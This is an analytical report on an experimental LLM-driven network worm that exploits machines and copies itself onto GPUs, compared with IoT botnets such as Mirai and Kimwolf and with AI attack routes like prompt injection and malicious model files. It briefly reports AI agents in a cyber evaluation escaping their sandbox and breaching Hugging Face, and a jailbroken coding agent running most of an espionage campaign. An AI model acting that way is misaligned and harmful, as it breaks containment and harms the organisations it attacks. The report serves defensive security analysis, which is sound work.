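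The worm first looks for other computers on the network and examines the services they run. A language model then proposes a plan. In separate steps, the model checks the plan against earlier failures, chooses an action, summarises the result and assesses whether the attack is progressing. After repeated failures, the worm tries another suspected weakness or moves on to another computer. Once it has administrator access, it installs a copy of itself. If that computer has a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU), the copy can run the language model there. Copies on weaker machines send their questions to an infected machine with such a GPU, so the attacker pays nothing for computing and doesn't need an account that an AI company could block.

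The model, which Guan and colleagues do not name, was an unmodified open one from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They argue that such a small model can succeed because the surrounding software supplies what it lacks, including a memory of earlier findings, guidance on attack techniques and ready-made tools for copying the worm.

The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated Linux servers, Windows computers and Internet-of-Things devices. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, and others were mistakes such as default passwords or web forms open to SQL injection. They ran the experiment 15 times. Each run started from one infected machine and lasted seven days.

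| Average result after seven days | Number | Share of 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | Not applicable |
| Machines with administrator access | 23.1 | 70.0% |
| Machines running a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 61.8% |

Guan and colleagues state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70.0%. They seem to have used the wrong denominator, since 23.1 divided by the 31.3 identified weaknesses is 73.8%. The error is small, but neither figure is the share of machines that helped spread the worm, which was 61.8%.

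Only 44% of the worm's attempts gained administrator access. About two thirds of the failures happened because the model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm still succeeded because other copies could try the same machine again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 82% (1 − 0.56³).

Three more machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is probably the most worrying result, because many organisations take longer than a few weeks to install a patch. But the worm could look up public advisories about these flaws, so the result doesn't show that it can discover unknown ones.

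In the main experiment, Guan and colleagues served all the model's answers from a shared pool of GPUs instead of from the infected machines, so that they could run several test networks at once. They tested the takeover of real GPUs separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They acknowledge that the shared pool may have let the worm spread faster than it would have from a single GPU.

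### How far the Toronto result carries over to real networks

Real networks are monitored and irregular, while the test network had no antivirus program, active firewall or hardened machines. Every computer the worm reached had a weakness, so it never spent days attacking a well-maintained one. Guan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Because they gave the worm no means of hiding, the experiment also did not test whether it could escape detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore calls the result stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It notes that dividing a network into separate parts, isolating infected machines, revoking credentials and installing patches would all still interrupt the spread.

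The worm was also slow, adding about three machines a day. An alert security team would have many chances to notice its repeated scans, its failed attacks, or a large language model running on a company's GPU. Many office networks probably have no suitable GPU, but the worm could then keep using machines it had infected elsewhere.

Guan and colleagues reply that these are limits of their prototype, since better models will write fewer faulty attacks and criminals will add the missing concealment. That is reasonable for the faulty code, which caused most of the failures. Concealment is less certain, because a worm that has to try many attacks against an unfamiliar computer will produce some activity that monitoring could detect, even with a better model. Repeating the experiment with ordinary monitoring switched on and most machines properly patched would be more informative than a higher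 score on the same network.

Parts of an adaptive worm have already appeared in real attacks. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a jailbroken copy of Claude Code carried out 80% to 90% of the operations by itself. Cross describes how agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their sandbox in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where defenders took about four and a half days to contain them. In both cases a model chose many of the steps in an attack on real organisations, but neither account describes a program that installed itself on one victim's computer and used it to infect the next.

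## Internet-of-Things malware and how the risks compare

The Toronto worm attacked imitation Internet-of-Things (IoT) devices in a laboratory, but malware has been infecting real ones, such as routers, cameras and television boxes, for at least a decade. Attackers usually gather infected devices into a *botnet*, a group that one operator controls. The operator can then launch a *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attack, in which all the devices send traffic to a target until it can no longer serve its visitors.

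### How Mirai spread

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, is the best-documented IoT botnet. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its history from its source code, data from decoy devices, and recorded scans of a block of 4.7 million internet addresses.

A device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted Telnet, an old method of logging in remotely. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings for particular cameras, video recorders and routers. If a pair worked, the device sent the address and login to a report server. A separate loader program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy shut out rival malware, began scanning and waited for orders to attack.

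A device whose password was on the list could survive a few visits by luck. If each visit tried 10 of the 62 pairs, with every pair equally likely, the chance that at least one of n visits included the right pair was

1 − (52/62)ⁿ

The chance is 16% for one visit and 83% for ten. With thousands of infected devices scanning constantly, one would soon try the right pair.

Mirai had 834 devices scanning after one minute, about 11,000 infected after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. Growth slowed sharply after the first ten minutes, and the number of infections then took almost eight hours to double, on average. Antonakakis and colleagues put the initial doubling time at 75 minutes. That fits the 20-hour total if the count starts from one device, since 16 doublings give 65,536, but it doesn't reflect how uneven the growth was.

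The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, then peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers. Deutsche Telekom, one of the affected providers, patched its customers' routers soon afterwards. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained.

The attack on Dyn came on 21 October 2016, before the peak. Dyn ran servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into internet addresses. While those servers were overloaded, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services, because some of the targeted Dyn servers handled PlayStation's addresses and the same botnet attacked other game companies that day. Only 71% of the roughly 107,000 internet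 addresses that took part also appeared in Mirai's scans, so machines outside the botnet may have helped.

Most of the devices Mirai infected were weak and scanned at under 250 bytes per second, though they may have paused scanning to do other work. Mirai was dangerous because it infected so many devices and their owners had no reason to notice.

### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Someone published Mirai's source code on 30 September 2016, and competing operators soon built their own versions. Two newer botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, have produced much larger attacks. In November 2025 Cloudflare recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second that it linked to Aisuru, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks*. That attack was nearly six times as large as the biggest of 2024, and about 50 times as large as Mirai's 2016 attack on journalist Brian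 Krebs's website.

Aisuru infected routers, cameras and similar Linux devices, while Kimwolf infected Android devices, mainly cheap television boxes. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security company XLab, attributes both to one group because a single server distributed both programs and some copies carried the same unusual signing certificate. XLab also thinks Kimwolf took part in, or even led, many attacks that others blamed on Aisuru. Unit 42 agrees that the operators are the same. Krebs on Security (2026) cites XLab's research but concludes that a different group appears to run Aisuru. XLab's evidence seems stronger, though attribution from shared code and servers is never certain.

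A home router normally blocks unrequested incoming connections, so outsiders should not be able to reach a television box behind it. Kimwolf got around this with *residential proxies*, services that let paying customers send their internet traffic through other people's home connections. Some homes are part of these services because a phone app or television box contains hidden proxy software.

Proxy services are supposed to stop their customers from reaching other devices in the home. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, found that Kimwolf's operators had got past this restriction at IPIDEA, reportedly the world's largest residential proxy network. They looked for Android devices whose manufacturers had left a debugging feature switched on. The feature, meant for factory tests, lets anyone on the same network take full control of the device without a password.

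Krebs on Security gives the example of a house guest whose phone has hidden proxy software. When the guest joins the home Wi-Fi, the home's internet connection appears for rent on a proxy service. An attacker rents it, finds a digital photo frame and a television box on the network, and infects both. The devices stay infected after the guest leaves.

IPIDEA blamed an old testing module and closed the gap on 28 December 2025. By then, Kimwolf had already recovered from one attempt to shut down its control servers, growing from almost nothing to two million infected systems in a couple of days, according to Brundage.

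Kimwolf's operators also make money without attacking websites. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that they sold access to victims' home internet connections and were paid to install other companies' software. XLab found that most of the botnet's commands were for relaying traffic. An infected television may therefore still work while someone else uses its owner's internet connection to commit fraud.

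### The March 2026 disruption and later activity

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, the four had infected more than three million devices. The operators rented the botnets to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from victims. Some victims reported losses and repair costs of tens of thousands of dollars.

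The authorities seized domains and servers, which cut the operators off from many of their devices but did not repair the devices. Six weeks earlier, Unit 42 had found a version of Kimwolf designed to survive such seizures. It could look up new control servers through a public blockchain, which no domain company can switch off, and it had a hidden backup server on the Tor network. Unit 42 found this version before the operation, so the finding doesn't show that it survived, but seizing servers alone was unlikely to shut it down.

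Later figures for the overall trend conflict. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that the network company Netscout counted 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost a quarter more than a year earlier. Very large attacks rose by 1,286%, and Netscout attributes much of this to operators associated with Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and their successors. But Link11, a company that defends European organisations, saw attacks fall by 42% in the same period, according to ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*. The ITPro article attributes the fall partly to the March operation. Neither comparison can isolate the operation's effect, because both include almost three months before it took place.

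In August 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described a new botnet that had been active since July and reused Mirai's attack code. Evooo1Bot breaks in through at least ten published flaws, whose catalogue numbers date from 2007 to 2025, and can turn a device into a proxy that lets the attacker reach the network behind it. Poireault does not say how many devices it has infected. Another botnet, Popa, forced millions of television boxes to relay traffic over four years. In June 2026, Krebs on Security reported that researchers had linked Popa to NetNut, a commercial proxy provider.

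Old malware remains common too. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving IoT devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct malicious programs, and some of the traffic targeted a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. These figures cover blocked attempts against one company's customers, not infections, and may not represent the whole internet. Germany became the top target largely because one campaign repeatedly attacked a single chemical manufacturer.

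### Why nobody knows how many devices are infected

Researchers usually see internet addresses instead of devices. A home's address may change several times a week, so one television box can look like many. Several infected devices in the same home can also share one address and look like a single device. If observers see A addresses over some period, the number of infected devices is roughly

N = A × d / (c × s)

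Here d is the average number of infected devices behind each address, c is the number of addresses each device uses during the period, and s is the share of infected devices that the observers can see.

XLab took over one of Kimwolf's control domains and saw about 2.7 million IP addresses in three days. If each device used an average of 1.5 addresses, no two devices shared an address, and XLab saw every device, there were 1.8 million devices. If XLab saw only 80% of the devices, there were 2.25 million. The values for addresses per device and the share of devices seen are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well.

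XLab estimates that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices. On 4 December 2025 it counted 1.83 million addresses, and devices changing addresses distort a one-day count less than a longer one. Someone else had just taken down other Kimwolf servers, which drove more devices to the domain XLab controlled. The count may still have missed some devices, because XLab could see only part of the botnet and people in different time zones switch their televisions off at different hours.

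Synthient estimated that Kimwolf had infected about two million devices, but it saw around 12 million IP addresses a week, or about six per device. For Mirai, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded scans from 55.4 million addresses over seven months. They also counted the machines scanning at the start of each hour and found that the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. Counting every address as an infected device would have overstated Mirai's peak size by a factor of about 90.

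The Justice Department's figure of three million infected devices covers four botnets, and its announcement does not explain how investigators arrived at it. Aisuru and Kimwolf infected some of the same devices in late 2025, so adding their totals would count those devices twice. Help Net Security's range of one to four million devices for Aisuru and Kimwolf fairly indicates how uncertain the counts are.

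Counts of attacks are even less consistent. XLab reported that Kimwolf issued 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025, while the Justice Department's court documents attribute just over 25,000 to it in total. The two must have counted different things. Perhaps XLab counted every target address and the Justice Department counted every order from an operator. Antonakakis and colleagues had the same problem with Mirai and merged 64,000 recorded commands into 15,194 attacks.

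### A comparison by route

The table compares IoT malware with three of the AI routes covered earlier. Its data come from each field's own records, which use different methods and units.

| | IoT malware | Content that an assistant reads | Downloaded model | Code that a model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Factory password, known flaw, open debugging feature or malware installed before sale | Email, web page, image or repository | File or script from a public site | Insecure code or an invented package name |
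| What executes | Malware on the device | Actions the assistant is allowed to take | Code in the download, or the model's altered answers | The finished program or installed package |
| User action | Plugs the device in | Makes an ordinary request | Loads the model, and sometimes runs a command | Accepts and runs the code |
| Exposed population | Owners of devices reachable from the internet or through a proxy | Users of assistants that read strangers' content | People who download from unreliable publishers | Programmers who don't check the output, and their users |
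| Persistence | Until a restart for Mirai; longer for Kimwolf | Often one session, unless the attack changes files or settings | Until the user deletes the file and anything it installed | Until someone corrects the program |
| Spread | Automatic, or through a separate loader | Self-copying in simulations | By download | By reuse of the code or package |
| Detection | Traffic to control servers and targets | Mostly in the provider's or user's own logs | Scans of public files | Code review and security tests |
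| Repair | Patch, new password or new device | Better training and tighter permissions | Removal, clean copy and new credentials | Corrected code |
| Main victim | Whoever the botnet attacks | The user or their employer | The person who downloads it | The program's owner and users |
| Largest confirmed scale | Over 3 million infected devices in four botnets | Individual incidents, with no total | 2,428 downloads in one scan, infections unknown | One malicious package under an invented name, infections unknown |

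Mirai infected cameras without any action by their owners, whereas most AI attacks need someone to ask a question, load a model or run a program. This requirement limits the speed of AI attacks, but the actions are often so ordinary that it offers little protection. The difference also shrinks when an AI agent works without supervision.

Devices infected with Mirai found new victims themselves. The version of Kimwolf that Unit 42 analysed no longer contains code for scanning or breaking into devices; separate programs do that. A botnet can therefore reach a huge number of homes without being a worm. AI attacks could also reach many people without an injection that copies itself, if the attacker can send a million emails.

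**Persistence.** Restarting a device removed the original Mirai, but another infected device could soon find the restarted one if its password hadn't changed. Kimwolf starts again whenever an infected television box restarts. The effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, unless the injection has changed an agent's standing instructions.

**Detection.** Homeowners have difficulty detecting an infected television box, but outsiders can often do so because the box has to contact a control server and send traffic, both of which researchers can observe. Synthient has a web page where visitors can check whether Kimwolf has used their IP address.

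A successful prompt injection may leave evidence only in the records of one company and its AI provider, neither of which has to publish them. The lack of a large victim count is therefore weaker evidence of safety for prompt injections than it would be for botnets. Malicious model files are easier to count because anyone can examine a public repository.

An infected camera mostly harms the company under attack, such as Dyn, while the camera's owner may lose some internet speed. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer therefore has much reason to pay for a repair. When an AI assistant leaks a company's private data, the victim is a customer who can complain to the developer or buy another product. This gives AI developers a stronger incentive to fix security flaws than camera makers have, except where insecure generated code mainly harms the people who use the finished program.

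**Scale.** The Justice Department's figure of three million counts devices that attackers had already hijacked, whereas the 2,428 are downloads, not necessarily infections. The first number is about 1,200 times the second, but that ratio means very little because they measure different things. The package worm that left more than 2,500 public repositories of stolen data is a somewhat fairer comparison, although it was ordinary malware.

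An infected developer's computer can also be worth more to an attacker than an infected device. A camera provides a little bandwidth and perhaps its pictures, while a developer's computer may hold publishing tokens of the kind that package worms steal. A small number of AI incidents could therefore cause serious harm, but no source measures the harm from botnets and AI attacks in the same way.

### Patches and retraining

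A flaw in a router usually has a definite fix. If the manufacturer corrects the faulty code, or the owner replaces the factory password, the same attack stops working. Developers can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but no single patch removes the tendency.

However, the fix often doesn't reach the router. The manufacturer may have gone out of business or ended support, and many owners never install updates. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that manufacturers often have no way to contact their devices' owners. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once.

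Suppose a manufacturer issues a perfect patch for a million routers and 60% of them receive it. The attack then fails on 600,000 routers and works as well as before on the other 400,000. Now suppose a developer retrains an assistant with a million users and reduces the success rate of an injection from 5% to 0.5%. Everyone benefits, but nobody is completely safe. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts against one user, the chance of at least one success would fall from 99% to 39%:

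1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99,  1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The real chances could be lower because such attempts are rarely independent, but a hosted assistant still needs both a better model and limits on what it can do.

No patch can guarantee that a downloaded model will ignore a prompt injection, and the model's developers can't update the copies on other people's computers. If a company builds an open model into a product and then stops maintaining the product, it will be much like an abandoned router.

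Central updates can also be unsafe. Mirai got into Deutsche Telekom's routers through the remote-management system, which also helped the company patch them quickly. The Plugin4Shell flaw in coding agents similarly made automatic updates a way to deliver malicious code. In both cases, securing the update system is better than turning it off, which would leave other flaws unpatched.

### Do AI systems repeat the mistakes of connected devices?

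Much of the evidence supports the view that AI companies are repeating old mistakes. The television boxes that Kimwolf infected shipped with a debugging feature switched on, and PyTorch for years loaded model files in a way that could run a stranger's code. Both defaults saved developers some work and exposed users without their knowledge.

People also get both kinds of product from suppliers they know nothing about. Many of the infected television boxes had no recognised brand and were advertised as giving free access to paid video services. The malicious chatbots on Hugging Face came from an unknown account and were advertised as refusing fewer requests. Both attackers offered something reputable suppliers generally do not, which may have attracted users willing to take a risk.

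A third similarity is misplaced trust in whatever is already inside. Home networks are often secured on the assumption that devices behind the router are safe, but a guest's phone may be infected. EchoLeak showed that Microsoft's Copilot similarly treated the contents of a company's mailbox as safe. Restricting access between devices or between data sources would reduce the harm in both settings.

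The opposing view is that AI presents a different kind of risk. The strongest argument for it is that a password check has a correct answer, so a tester can confirm that a camera is secure against Mirai's original attack by trying all 62 username and password pairs. Testers cannot try every sentence or picture that might influence a language model, and even if they could, the model might respond differently the next time.

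Mirai's short list of passwords worked on products from dozens of manufacturers, while an altered picture optimised for one AI model often fails on another. But a few companies serve a large share of AI users, so a prompt injection that works on one popular assistant could reach all of its users until the company changes the product.

Depending on its permissions, an AI agent may be able to read a contract, write an email in its owner's name and submit code to an employer, none of which a household camera can do. Permissions vary much more between agents than between cameras of the same model.

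Both views are partly right. Malicious model files, unsafe defaults and careless updates are familiar mistakes that developers could easily avoid with existing remedies. The tendency to follow injected instructions is a newer problem that comes from the way models process text and images, so developers can't assume that a patch is coming.

### What the law requires

The law is more specific about devices than about AI. In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have applied to consumer connected products since April 2024. Each product must have a unique password or let the user choose one. The manufacturer must also publish a way to report flaws and state how long it will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer can state a short one.

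The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers software as well as devices. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must have secure default settings, and manufacturers must deal with security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically unless the user turns this off.

These rules would have prevented many of Mirai's original infections if they had existed and manufacturers had obeyed them. The UK's password rule is less clearly suited to Kimwolf, because the debugging feature required no password. The EU's requirement for secure defaults fits that case better. Either law is hard to enforce against a no-name brand sold through an online marketplace, though both place duties on importers and distributors. Neither law protects a British or European website from infected devices in Brazil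 or India.

AI products have no equally simple rule. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to withstand attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and protect them against theft and tampering. An assistant that sorts someone's private email will usually not count as high-risk.

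The Cyber Resilience Act probably covers a coding agent sold for installation on a customer's computer. It generally does not cover chatbots that people use only through a website, or free software shared without a commercial purpose, which probably includes many of the models that hobbyists upload. The UK's device law does not cover standalone software, and the government's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI is voluntary.

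Even where the EU's rules apply, they may be hard to interpret. The Cyber Resilience Act forbids the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A factory password that appears in Mirai's list would clearly count. It is less clear whether an assistant has such a vulnerability if 2% of injections succeed. Every current assistant might fail a strict test, but a lenient test would require almost nothing.

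Rules for the software around the model would be easier to apply. A regulator could require agents to ask permission before running commands unless the user turns this off, and forbid programs from automatically running code in a downloaded model by default. It could also require developers to state how long they will maintain a model. An inspector could check compliance with any of these rules about as easily as checking a camera's password.
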